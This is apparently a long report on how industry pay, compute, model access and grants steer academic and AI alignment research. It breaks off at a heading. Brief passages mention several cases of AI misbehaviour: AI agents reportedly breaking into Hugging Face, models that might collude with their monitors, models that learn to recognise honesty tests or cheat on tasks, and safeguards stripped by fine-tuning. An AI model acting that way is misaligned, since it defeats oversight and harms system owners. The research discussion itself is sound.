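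The largest offers have grown since 2021. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). After adjusting for inflation, that is more than twenty times the 99th-percentile figure for 2021. Computer science PhD students at Harvard, by contrast, receive $4,205 a month, according to Parekh's *AI*, a newsletter post about the competition for researchers.

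In 2023, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argued in *Science* that industry increasingly dominated computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, the three main ingredients of modern AI research (MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* summarises the article). Miserocchi and colleagues report that more than 45 percent of AI conference papers have at least one author from industry.

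### What people publish after they move

Many of the machine learning researchers interviewed for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) said moving to industry had not fundamentally changed the type of research they did. Those at start-ups said their goals had become much more applied. Later studies of publications suggest a bigger change.

Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who joined one of six large companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft) with researchers who took tenure-track jobs, following each for five years before and after the move. Five years after the move, those at the companies were publishing 57 percent fewer papers than expected from the comparison. Their AI papers fell by 46 percent and their papers in other areas of computing by 65 percent.

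Suppose a researcher would have written two AI papers and two others a year at a university. At one of these companies, they would write about 1.1 AI papers and 0.7 others, so AI would make up 61 percent of their published work instead of half. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the moves reduce the number of papers published each year by about 1,050 in AI and 1,978 in other areas of computing. They treat this estimate with caution because, before they moved, the researchers who joined companies had been increasing their output faster than those who stayed, perhaps to get hired, and might have slowed down anyway.

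Researchers who publish less on a subject after joining a company may still be working on it, because companies keep some results secret. Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after leaving academia, researchers wrote 64 percent fewer papers than people who had moved between universities, but obtained more than six times as many patents. Among AI subjects, the fall in papers that Miserocchi and colleagues found was largest in core AI and computer vision and smallest in language processing. They suspect that secrecy explains most of the general decline, and that companies did relatively more language research because they had the data and computing power for it. They can't test this without seeing the unpublished work.

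Studies disagree about whether the remaining papers are better or worse. Miserocchi and colleagues report that *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found that moving to industry raised researchers' citations only temporarily. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and other colleagues, 2025) found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave, and that their work then tended to become less novel and have less impact. But Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six companies became more likely to write highly cited AI papers, and less likely to write highly cited papers on other computing subjects. The 2025 study and Miserocchi and colleagues could both be right if companies have made their researchers' AI work more prominent without making it more original.

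### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, studied AI papers that researchers had posted online up to August 2020. An algorithm grouped words that often appeared together in the papers' abstracts, which produced 557 usable topics. Klinger and colleagues then measured diversity in three ways, one of which was

diversity = sum over all pairs of topics of (share of first topic × share of second topic × distance between them)

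Two topics are far apart if they rarely appear in the same paper. A field with only two topics, 0.8 apart, scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20 if it divides its work equally between them, and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 ≈ 0.07 if 90 percent of its work is on one of them.

By this measure, the diversity of AI research increased greatly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. There was little sign of a later decline, except in some of the checks that used other methods. The data end before the release of ChatGPT, so they can't show how the recent concentration on language models has affected diversity.

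Klinger and colleagues compared samples of 1,000 papers and found that those with company authors were less diverse in topic than the rest on every measure. The difference was less certain in comparisons of individual organisations. After allowing for the number of papers each organisation published, it was clearly distinguishable from chance in only five of 18 versions of the analysis. The organisations with the narrowest research included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley.

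Companies specialised in language, computer vision, recommendation systems, advertising and the hardware that deep learning needs. They also specialised in a safety-related topic, adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make an AI system fail. Academics did relatively more work on health, on law and ethics, and on methods other than deep learning.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division within safety research. It compared 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came to depend on academics. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with high-stakes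 problems after release, such as errors in medical or financial uses.

Academic and industry researchers may differ less in what they study than they once did. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites a study by Shao and colleagues of 50,248 scholars in several fields, including computing. In that study, the gap gradually shrank and then stayed about the same in recent years.

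### Do academics follow the companies?

Companies pay directly for only a small part of academic AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the acknowledgements in papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10 percent of papers acknowledged funding from companies and 51 percent from public or non-profit funders. The company share peaked at 11 percent in 2020 and fell to 9 percent by 2022. Authors don't always acknowledge their funders, so the true shares may be higher. But if companies have drawn most academics towards their topics, they have probably done it by some means other than grants.

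Company research may get more attention, which would give academics who want recognition a reason to work on the same subjects. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a guest post on a University of Hong Kong blog, reports that industry papers had a 19 percent chance of being among the most cited tenth of their year, about twice the chance for academic papers. But academic papers were more likely to be among the most disruptive tenth, with a 10 percent chance compared with 8 percent for industry papers. Disruption measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on.

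For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics in university AI networks. One described the "enormous amount of money" in AI as having a "gravitational influence" on universities. Academics clearly feel this pull, but the interviews don't show how many changed topic because of it. They would probably have taken up deep learning without company money or attention, because it worked. They may also benefit from working with companies, which can supply data, engineers and interesting technical problems (Yue 2023, *I, Google*).

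Academics can also respond by working on what companies neglect. Kitcher's prize-seeking chemists left the favoured method once it became crowded, and an academic who can't outspend Google on language models has a similar reason to work on something else. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends alignment and safety to academics who fear that important research now takes too many resources for a university. Some academics were already working on safety. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models and found that 48 percent came entirely from academic and non-profit teams, while 21 percent came entirely from companies.

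### Students who train for industry jobs

Students have good reason to choose topics that companies value. Miserocchi and colleagues studied the first jobs of 148,080 computing researchers, about 7.7 percent of whom joined one of the six companies in the year after their highest degree. Each AI paper published before graduating was associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of joining one of these companies, but with no difference in the chance of getting a tenure-track job. Each paper in another area of computing was associated with a 0.1 percentage point lower chance of joining one of the companies and a slightly higher chance of getting a tenure-track job.

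Students who already want to work for Google may write more AI papers, so these figures don't show that the papers got them the jobs. For better evidence, Miserocchi and colleagues used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. They compared accepted and rejected authors who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, giving more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in review scores, background and previous jobs.

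Having a paper accepted raised an author's chance of working for one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after a year. For students and postdocs, the increase reached 9.4 points after three years. The accepted papers still had slightly better scores after the weighting, so their quality may explain part of the effect. But the conference programme is also a convenient list of talented students for companies to recruit from, and Google, Amazon and Meta have sponsored the conference every year since 2017.

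This evidence shows what companies reward, but it doesn't measure how many students choose a different topic as a result, which could be a large number. In the 1990s, new American mathematicians turned away from crowded fields much more than established mathematicians did, partly because they were looking for jobs. With most new AI PhDs now going into industry, a student who ignores what companies want takes a bigger risk than a tenured professor does.

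The ICLR results also mean that if a funder's fellowship helps a student publish a good first paper, the student may then get an industry job offer and leave academia.

### What AI researchers want from an employer

Money seems to influence AI researchers' moves more than freedom does. Sanders and Schneier urge universities to compete by offering intellectual freedom and public purpose. They cite a finding that industry jobs that allow publishing pay about 20 percent less, a discount similar to the one Stern found.

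In AI, the difference in pay is usually too large for such a discount to cancel out. Akcigit and colleagues found that leaving academia raised AI researchers' earnings by 63 percent compared with moving to another university. A researcher who could earn $100,000 at the new university could earn $163,000 at a company. If freedom were worth 20 percent of the company salary, the company job would still be worth about $130,000 to them. Among scientists in general, leaving academia raised earnings by only 23 percent, so the company job would be worth about $98,000, slightly less than the university job. This may be why universities find AI researchers unusually hard to keep, although the calculation leaves out people who value freedom so much that they never consider leaving.

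Researchers also want the means to do their work. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Afterward, the share of young academics leaving each year for large, long-established companies rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while the share leaving for other companies didn't change. Akcigit and colleagues attribute the rise to the data and computing power of the large companies, which could also afford to pay more.

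Having a paper accepted at ICLR made male students and postdocs more likely to join one of the six companies, but made women about 7 percentage points more likely to have a tenure-track job one or two years later. The women may have cared more about academic work, or universities may have been trying harder to hire women. Job moves can't show which explanation is right, because they depend on what employers offer as well as on what researchers want.

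Some researchers leave a company over how it treats safety or ethics, and others are dismissed. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in 2024 over the company's priorities and joined Anthropic, a rival frontier lab. Klinger and colleagues recount how Google opposed a paper on the risks of large language models and, in the dispute that followed, dismissed two leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

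These cases can't show how common such motives are. A company's retention rate couldn't either, because people may stay for the work, the cause or shares they would lose by leaving. But Leike's choice suggests that a researcher who objects to one lab may prefer another lab to a university.

### Does frontier lab hiring drain alignment research from universities?

People who worry about a drain of academics into industry say universities do things companies can't easily replace. Sanders and Schneier emphasise independent criticism. Miserocchi and colleagues make a similar argument about security, robotics and software testing, where public research fell sharply among people who joined the six companies. Academics in these areas can check whether a company's systems are safe and publish what they find without its permission. Professors who leave also stop training students. Jim Collins, an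 MIT professor quoted by Parekh, compares this to companies "eating seed corn".

On the other hand, frontier labs employ people to do alignment research, and many of them might otherwise have worked on something else. In Strauss and colleagues' data, safety and reliability made up 15 to 18 percent of the companies' generative AI papers, depending on how one reads the totals, compared with 12 to 13 percent of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. But the universities published about twice as many safety and reliability papers, 795 compared with 383.

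Counts of alignment research at AI companies depend on what is included. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) included only technical work that could help to prevent large-scale accidents or misuse, and found just 80 papers. The labs may have done much more without publishing it. Unpublished work can make a lab's own models safer, but it does little to help researchers elsewhere and can't help to train students.

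Whether a hire harms alignment research depends on what the person would have done otherwise. Universities lose nothing when a lab's alignment team hires a new PhD who would have left to build advertising software. But if the team hires a professor who would have trained one student a year for the next ten years, universities lose a great deal, and the labs lose some of their own future recruits.

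Universities can't employ most of the people they train. If a professor trains ten students over a career and the number of professors stays the same, only one of the ten can take over the post, so the other nine need jobs elsewhere. Frontier labs are a good place for many of them. Hiring by these labs becomes a problem when they also take the student who would have become the next professor, or when the field needs two or three new professors for every one it has. Alignment research probably has this problem, because it is trying to grow and already has too few supervisors.

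## Does access to computing power and models steer machine learning research?

Cheaper tools can bring scientists into a line of research, and the best evidence comes from mouse genetics. In machine learning, the main tools are computing power and models. A lack of computing power keeps most academics from training large models from scratch, but it probably has less influence on the many topics that researchers can study with a model someone else has trained.

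### Mice and motion sensors

In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted the mice had to get costly licences and report to DuPont every year, and DuPont claimed rights over their later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999, agreements between the NIH and DuPont replaced these conditions with a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

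Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used the agreements to study what happens when a research tool becomes easier to get. Geneticists who create a mouse publish a paper about it, and later users of the mouse cite that paper. Murray and colleagues tracked citations to 2,171 of these papers until 2006 and compared the 130 mice covered by the agreements with mice made by other methods, which had become no easier to get.

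Citations to the newly accessible mice rose by 30 percent relative to the others. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38 percent, while the 13 percent rise among earlier users could have been due to chance. Papers using the mice also covered more subjects, with 26 percent more keywords that were new to research on that mouse. The keywords came from the citation database, not the researchers, so relabelling is an unlikely explanation.

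The effect also grew from 22 percent in the first few years to 43 percent later, and the mice stayed cheap throughout. By contrast, winners of targeted NIH grants, whose funding was temporary, tended to drift away from the topic within a few years.

Some of the newcomers may have switched from another kind of mouse, which would make the agreements look more effective than they were. A laboratory new to a mouse may also have been studying the same disease for years. The team's published article, *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), shows that the agreements didn't reduce the number of new engineered mice, which rules out one possible drawback.

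The kind of research that grew depended on which restriction the NIH had removed. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and basic research with them grew after the agreement. Academics could already get Onco mice but had needed further licences as their work moved towards applications, and applied research with these mice grew after the agreement.

*Understanding Team Knowledge Production* examines another sudden fall in cost. After hackers opened up Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor for video games, researchers could track movement cheaply. Research teams then had less need for specialists in motion sensing, and specialists from other areas could take part more easily.

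In both cases, a cheaper tool made it less expensive to enter a topic. Even with a $1.5 million grant, moving to bacteria was worth $60,000 less to the hypothetical virologist than staying with influenza. Closing that gap took another $200,000 in grant money, but lending the virologist a machine that would otherwise have cost $60,000 would also close it.

Whether the loan is cheaper for the funder depends on how many people can share the machine. If ten scientists apply and three win, buying a machine for each applicant costs $600,000, the same as adding $200,000 to each of the three grants. If all ten can share one machine, the funder spends $60,000. A patent licence or a model that anyone can download is cheaper still, because adding a user costs almost nothing. Compute is harder to share, because a chip running one person's experiment isn't available for someone else's.

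### How large is the compute gap?

Most AI research runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) called the gap in access to computing power between large companies and less prestigious universities the "compute divide". They found that large technology companies and the top 50 universities had become more prominent at major AI conferences since deep learning took off in 2012.

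Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined 650 notable models. In the early 2010s, academic laboratories produced about 65 percent of the models that used the most compute for their time, but by the early 2020s their share was about 10 percent. In 2021, teams with industry authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reported using hardware five times as powerful as other teams'.

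Besiroglu and colleagues also looked for a link between compute and topic. They counted terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from 25 subfields, published between 2012 and 2021. Where these terms became 10 percent more common, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.7 percent, and by 2.8 percent in language modelling.

Academics may have left these subfields because they couldn't afford the experiments. But companies also had commercial reasons to invest in language modelling, and they hired many of the academics who worked on it. Either of these would lower academics' share of papers, even if no academic dropped a topic for lack of GPUs.

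University computing hardware is modest. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for renting cloud compute. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's hardware at three out of five or lower. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents through social media and word of mouth, so frustrated researchers may have been more likely to answer.

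Most respondents used their GPUs to run existing models, fine-tune them (train them further on chosen examples) or train small ones. More than half analysed how models work. Only 17 percent pre-trained any models with up to a billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of general data.

Part of the barrier to pre-training was a lack of know-how. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training the language model Pythia-1B on four A100 data-centre GPUs would take 41 days with standard settings and 18 days with the best settings they found. A funder who paid for an engineer instead of more chips could therefore more than double the amount of pre-training some academics can do.

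The gap between industry and academia at the top of the field is wider in 2026 than when most of these studies began. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024 and that the research group Epoch AI found none from academia. They still rely on a 2024 survey for the state of university hardware.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three conferences on language processing. Among papers that reported their GPUs, the power of the typical paper's hardware rose nearly fourteenfold from 2020 to 2025, to the equivalent of four A100s. According to Allen and Taufer, the compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would increase 4,000-fold in five years. The two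 figures aren't strictly comparable, because training compute also depends on how long the chips run, but ordinary researchers have clearly fallen much further behind the largest projects.

### Is compute what researchers lack?

Having less compute than Google doesn't necessarily stop an academic from studying a topic. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed American AI researchers in 2022 and found that more of them said they were short of talent than of compute.

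*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the full results. Ninety percent of respondents rated specialised knowledge or skill as very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. They were also more likely to reject or abandon a project for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

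Academics and industry researchers surveyed by CSET reported using GPUs for a similar number of hours, though the academics may have had slower ones. Most academics didn't name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry. This seems to conflict with Akcigit and colleagues' view that large companies' compute and data drew young academics away after 2017. The two could both be true, because only a few percent of young academics left for those companies each year, and CSET surveyed academics who had stayed.

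The survey has other limits. About 530 people answered, from a list of roughly 31,000, months before the release of ChatGPT made large language models central to much more of the field. Researchers also adapt their plans to the compute they have. A student who chose a topic that suits four GPUs may never have to reject a project for lack of compute, even if compute determined the topic.

Three-quarters of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute, although 43 percent had never rejected one for that reason. Those who already used the most compute worried most about getting more. Free compute may therefore appeal mainly to people whose topics already depend on compute.

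Studies of published papers differ on how closely the amount of compute researchers use depends on their topic. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on large general-purpose models. Papers on pre-training used significantly more GPUs than the rest, but GPU use did not clearly differ between other areas or methods. Chen and colleagues found that research on AI agents, code and language modelling used more powerful hardware than research on grammar or sentiment.

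The results probably differ because the two studies grouped papers differently. Hao and colleagues put 86 percent of their papers into a single category, language processing, while Chen and colleagues divided that field into 29 topics. Both studies depend on what authors choose to report. Only 17 percent of Hao and colleagues' papers gave the number of GPUs, and when Hao and colleagues asked authors directly, nearly half had used more than they had reported.

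Chen and colleagues found that, among papers on the same topic from the same year, those with ten times the hardware ranked only 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. This comparison includes only experiments that researchers managed to run and publish, so it doesn't measure how much recognition academics lose by staying out of topics that need hundreds of GPUs.

There is less evidence about alignment research. Prolific's *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development* reports that 15 percent of practitioners named compute and resources as their biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work. More chose problems with human feedback, evaluation or theory. This is weak evidence, because human feedback was the most common answer and Prolific sells access to people who provide it. But the result fits the CSET survey, and much alignment research starts from an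 existing model.

### What different kinds of model access allow

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A company that keeps them private can still let outsiders use the model through an interface, and may let them fine-tune it on the company's computers. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run and modify a copy. Companies also save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and usually keep them private.

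| Access | What a researcher can do | A question this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Interface only | Send prompts and read the replies | Do a model's answers to unrelated questions reveal that it has just lied? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Does training a model to behave badly on one task make it behave badly elsewhere? |
| Open weights | Inspect and change a copy of the model | Can developers build safeguards that are hard to remove? |
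| Internal checkpoints | Compare the model at different stages of training | When did the model start to cheat on its tasks? |

The most capable models are often the ones whose internals are hardest to access, so working with a more accessible model doesn't always lead to better research. A researcher who wants to know how deceptive a frontier lab's newest model is may learn more by prompting it than by examining the internals of a weaker one. To find out why it deceives people, they would probably need to see its internals. If they can't, they may have to study the weaker model and hope that the two work alike.

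Checkpoints let researchers study how a model changed during training. For example, a model that passes every honesty test after training may have become honest, or it may have learned to recognise the tests. A researcher who can see only the finished model has to guess which, but one with checkpoints can look for a stage at which the model still lied openly and then study what changed.

In the mouse study, the type of restriction the NIH removed influenced which type of research grew. If access to models works the same way, free API credits will lead to more studies of models' outputs but few of their internals, however generous the credits are.

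Companies influence what academics study by deciding which models to release. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying it or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. By 2021, these papers made up about 3 percent of papers at the conference. In Hao and colleagues' sample, the most widely used models were Meta's Llama models, which have open weights.

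BERT was also unusually good, so academics might have studied it anyway, or studied another language model if Google had kept it private. A better test would copy the mouse study by comparing how research on a model changed after its owner released the weights with how research on a similar private model changed over the same period. If the release brought in new authors who asked new questions, it probably did more than move researchers from one model to another.

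Companies benefit from this influence. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that outsiders find faults and make improvements for free, and that new employees already know the company's tools. They also suggest that a popular open model can become a standard that discourages work on alternatives. Alignment researchers could therefore learn a great deal about one family of models and little about others.

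### Who offers compute and credits?

Current programmes range from national computing centres to small grants of credits. Not all of them make alignment research more attractive than other topics.

The largest American effort is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computing and other tools. Allen and Taufer report that its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to operate the permanent version. Earlier proposals for the whole resource came to $2.25 billion, according to Gelles and colleagues, so its eventual size is uncertain.

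NAIRR supports many kinds of AI research. If it makes an alignment experiment and an image recognition experiment each $20,000 cheaper, a researcher choosing between them has no new reason to prefer alignment. NAIRR could draw people away from alignment if other topics need more compute. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended that public programmes prioritise work that companies are likely to neglect, including safety and research on how models work inside.

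Shared resources may also fail to reach the people who need them most. On the national computing systems that US researchers already shared, about 71 percent of users between 2014 and 2023 came from the universities with the most research activity, and they used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Geneticists could get a mouse by filling in one page, but a researcher new to large clusters has to apply for time and then learn how to run experiments on them.

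The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, runs a free cluster for safety research, with 256 A100 GPUs and staff to help users. That is enough to give 64 researchers the four GPUs that a typical academic can use at once. According to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*, in September 2025 CAIS was accepting new outside applicants only if they had safety grants from the funder Schmidt Sciences. Under that rule, the cluster can make those grants more valuable, but it can't attract researchers who haven't won one.

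Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that publishes open-weight models, offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on such models. Researchers spend the credits on Tinker, the company's service for training models. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests topics that suit fine-tuning, such as whether narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour and whether attackers can train away a model's safeguards.

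For a typical academic, $50,000 in credits buys a lot of compute. At the 2024 cloud prices that Khandelwal and colleagues quote, $50,000 would rent eight A100s for about four and a half months, though Tinker's prices will differ. Harvard pays a computer science PhD student about the same amount in a year. But a professor can't pay a student with credits, and in the CSET survey, more researchers wanted to hire people than to buy compute. A researcher who has GPUs but no students might prefer $20,000 in cash to $50,000 in credits.

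Thinking Machines Lab also gives credits for other topics. *Announcing Research and Teaching Grants* offers $5,000 or more for research that uses Tinker, and $250 per student for university courses. The safety grants can steer researchers only if they are larger or easier to win than the other research grants. A researcher who could get $50,000 for either a safety project or another project would have no financial reason to choose safety.

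Funders can also pay for access with ordinary grants. For example, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered quick funding for API credits for using models. Such grants let researchers choose a model and switch if it proves unsuitable.

The available figures on these programmes don't show how many people changed topic. Allen and Taufer count the teams that NAIRR supported, and CAIS lists the papers that came from its cluster. Some of those papers are about detecting Android malware or finding weaknesses in software, and their authors could have been security researchers who used the free cluster for their usual work.

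As with targeted grants, a programme could measure its effect by using a lottery to choose among good applicants. It would have to count experiments that the losers ran on other hardware, since some would do the same project more slowly. It should also track what winners study after their access ends, since Thinking Machines' credits expire after 12 months, whereas geneticists could keep using the cheap mice for years.

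### What companies ask for in return

Free access from a company can limit what researchers publish. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), grantees must send the company any work that uses its materials or mentions it, and they can't publish that work until the company approves in writing. The company does not claim ownership of grantees' work, but they must give it a permanent licence to use the work for any legal purpose, including to train its models.

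For a few hundred dollars, researchers using the CAIS cluster trained Meta's Llama 2 until it refused fewer than 1 percent of harmful requests, and the result came up in discussions in the US Congress. If a grantee found the same weakness in a Thinking Machines model, the approval rule would allow the company to delay or block the paper.

It may never do so. The company encourages grantees to publish, and its list of topics includes how easily attackers can remove safeguards. But a researcher who expects an embarrassing result might choose a less contentious question, and outsiders would see only the papers the researcher did write.

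The company also has a commercial interest in the answers. It publishes open-weight models and sells a service for fine-tuning them, so it gains if research makes both safer. This can be a good reason to fund the work, and the results may help everyone. But it gives the company less reason to fund someone who suspects that nobody should release such models. The company has sole discretion over who gets grants, so an applicant with that suspicion may decide to propose something else.

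Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using open weights without a company grant. They may still have to accept the model's licence, but not the grant's terms. This is harder for research on checkpoints or other private material, which only the company can provide.

In the mouse agreements, the NIH negotiated with DuPont for all academics, most of whom would have had little bargaining power alone. A large funder could similarly ask AI companies for standard terms that let researchers publish without approval. Companies would probably still want to check papers for details that could help attackers, but the terms could give them 30 days to object, so they couldn't hold back a paper indefinitely.

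## What have grants and fellowships for alignment research achieved so far?

Alignment research is growing quickly, and most people who complete its best-known fellowships seem to go on to work in the field. But nobody seems to have compared fellows with rejected applicants, so we don't know how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. We know even less about the effect of grants, because funders mostly publish how much they gave and to whom.

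Much of this money is for "AI safety", which includes alignment research but also covers problems such as criminals misusing AI systems.

### Who pays, and for what

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Earlier that year, it offered $40 million in a call for technical research on AI safety. It argued that AI might transform the world within a decade and might pursue goals nobody had given it.

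Some of its money goes to university professors. *Event Recap* (2026), from Ohio State University's data science institute, TDAI, reports that the university's faculty have won more than $800,000, partly to study whether language models would collude with the systems that monitor them. In spring 2026 Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, was offering up to $5 million, and possibly more, for research on trustworthy AI, compared with up to $500,000 for using AI to predict how materials behave. A computer scientist who could do either had a financial reason to choose trustworthy AI, unless that call attracted far more competition.

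In 2023, the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on the safety of machine learning systems, with Open Philanthropy as a partner.

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave a single organisation, Resolution (formerly Sequent), four times the value of its 2025 call. Resolution does theoretical and experimental alignment research and wants AI systems to do part of the work. The grant guarantees $108 million, and another $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute Resolution needs. Resolution plans to pay well above the usual salaries at nonprofits and universities, although it can't match the shares that frontier labs give their staff. It will use the compute for AI assistance and for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for training large models.

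Making part of the grant conditional on hiring protects the funder if even these salaries don't attract enough good researchers. But Resolution could meet its target by hiring 20 people from other alignment groups, without adding anyone to the field. To find out whether the grant brought new people into the field, Coefficient Giving would need to know what each recruit would otherwise have been doing.

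The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute, supports outside researchers instead. It has more than £27 million and typically awards between £50,000 and £1 million per project, sometimes with compute and expert advice. It covers fields well outside machine learning, such as cryptography, economic theory and cognitive science. OpenAI's contribution of $7.5 million, described in its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, makes up about a fifth of the fund.

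OpenAI's money pays for more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved, and OpenAI has no say in choosing them. The researchers it funds had therefore decided to work on alignment before the money was available. Some might have gone ahead without it, as the rejected applicants to the Swedish research calls seem to have done. Others may have lacked the time or staff to carry out their proposals without the grant.

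### How much future funding depends on AI shares

Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told the news site Semafor in September 2026 that fortunes made in AI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Berger's projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would sell shares to the public, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Anthropic has since done so, according to Chen (2026) in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*.

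Donors will spend much of this money on other causes, but if even 2 percent went to AI safety, that would be $800 million a year. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) puts total spending in the hundreds of millions now, and Hazell expects it to pass $1 billion soon.

Chen asked what would happen if the frontier labs lost, say, 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter reported an estimate from Claude that the chance of this was 10 percent, but would personally have guessed higher. In such a crash, a donor with half their wealth in AI shares would lose 40 percent of their wealth, and one with nine-tenths in AI shares would lose 72 percent. Chen suspects that two of the field's main donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are heavily exposed to AI.

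Having several funders may not protect an organisation if they all depend on the same shares. The research nonprofit FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in 2025 from at least five sources, partly to survive changes in funding, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). They included a fund backed by Tallinn, a fund supported by the frontier labs' industry body, and Coefficient Giving.

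A crash would also make researchers cheaper to hire, because the labs would have less to offer them. In a boom, donors have more money, but researchers are more expensive to hire because the labs' shares are worth more. The amount of research that donations can pay for may therefore rise and fall less than the donations do.

Funding also poses a risk to independence. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, to help investigate. Stan worries that if such groups rely on fortunes made in AI, outside scrutiny of the labs will depend on how well the labs are doing.

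### What fellowships offer

The best-known fellowship is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which pairs fellows with experienced researchers for about three months. Its summer 2026 programme was its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Some fellows can continue for another six months or more.

MATS's terms have improved quickly. It offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute in summer 2026, and is offering a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of compute for summer 2027. In between, it ran its first autumn programme, with a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for compute. Housing and meals are also free.

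| MATS programme | Length | Stipend per week | Compute per week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $1,250 | $1,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | about $1,150 | about $1,850 |
| Summer 2027 | 12 weeks | $1,600 | $2,000 |

The newest stipend is about 65 percent more per week than Harvard pays its computer science PhD students, and comes to about $83,000 over a full year. That is enough to attract a student, but it would be a large pay cut for most people with an industry job.

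Other programmes last longer. Astra, run by the research centre Constellation in Berkeley, covers participants' costs for five months, according to *Astra Fellowship 2027* (Isaac O, 2026). Anthropic's fellowship lasted six months when it began and had only 10 to 15 places, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Fellows Program*.

In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) repeats an estimate that MATS accepts 5 to 8 percent of applicants. If that rate held for the summer 2026 programme, between 1,500 and 2,400 people applied for its 120 places. With so many applicants, MATS doesn't need to raise stipends to fill its places, though higher stipends might attract people who couldn't otherwise afford to leave a job.

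### Where the fellows go

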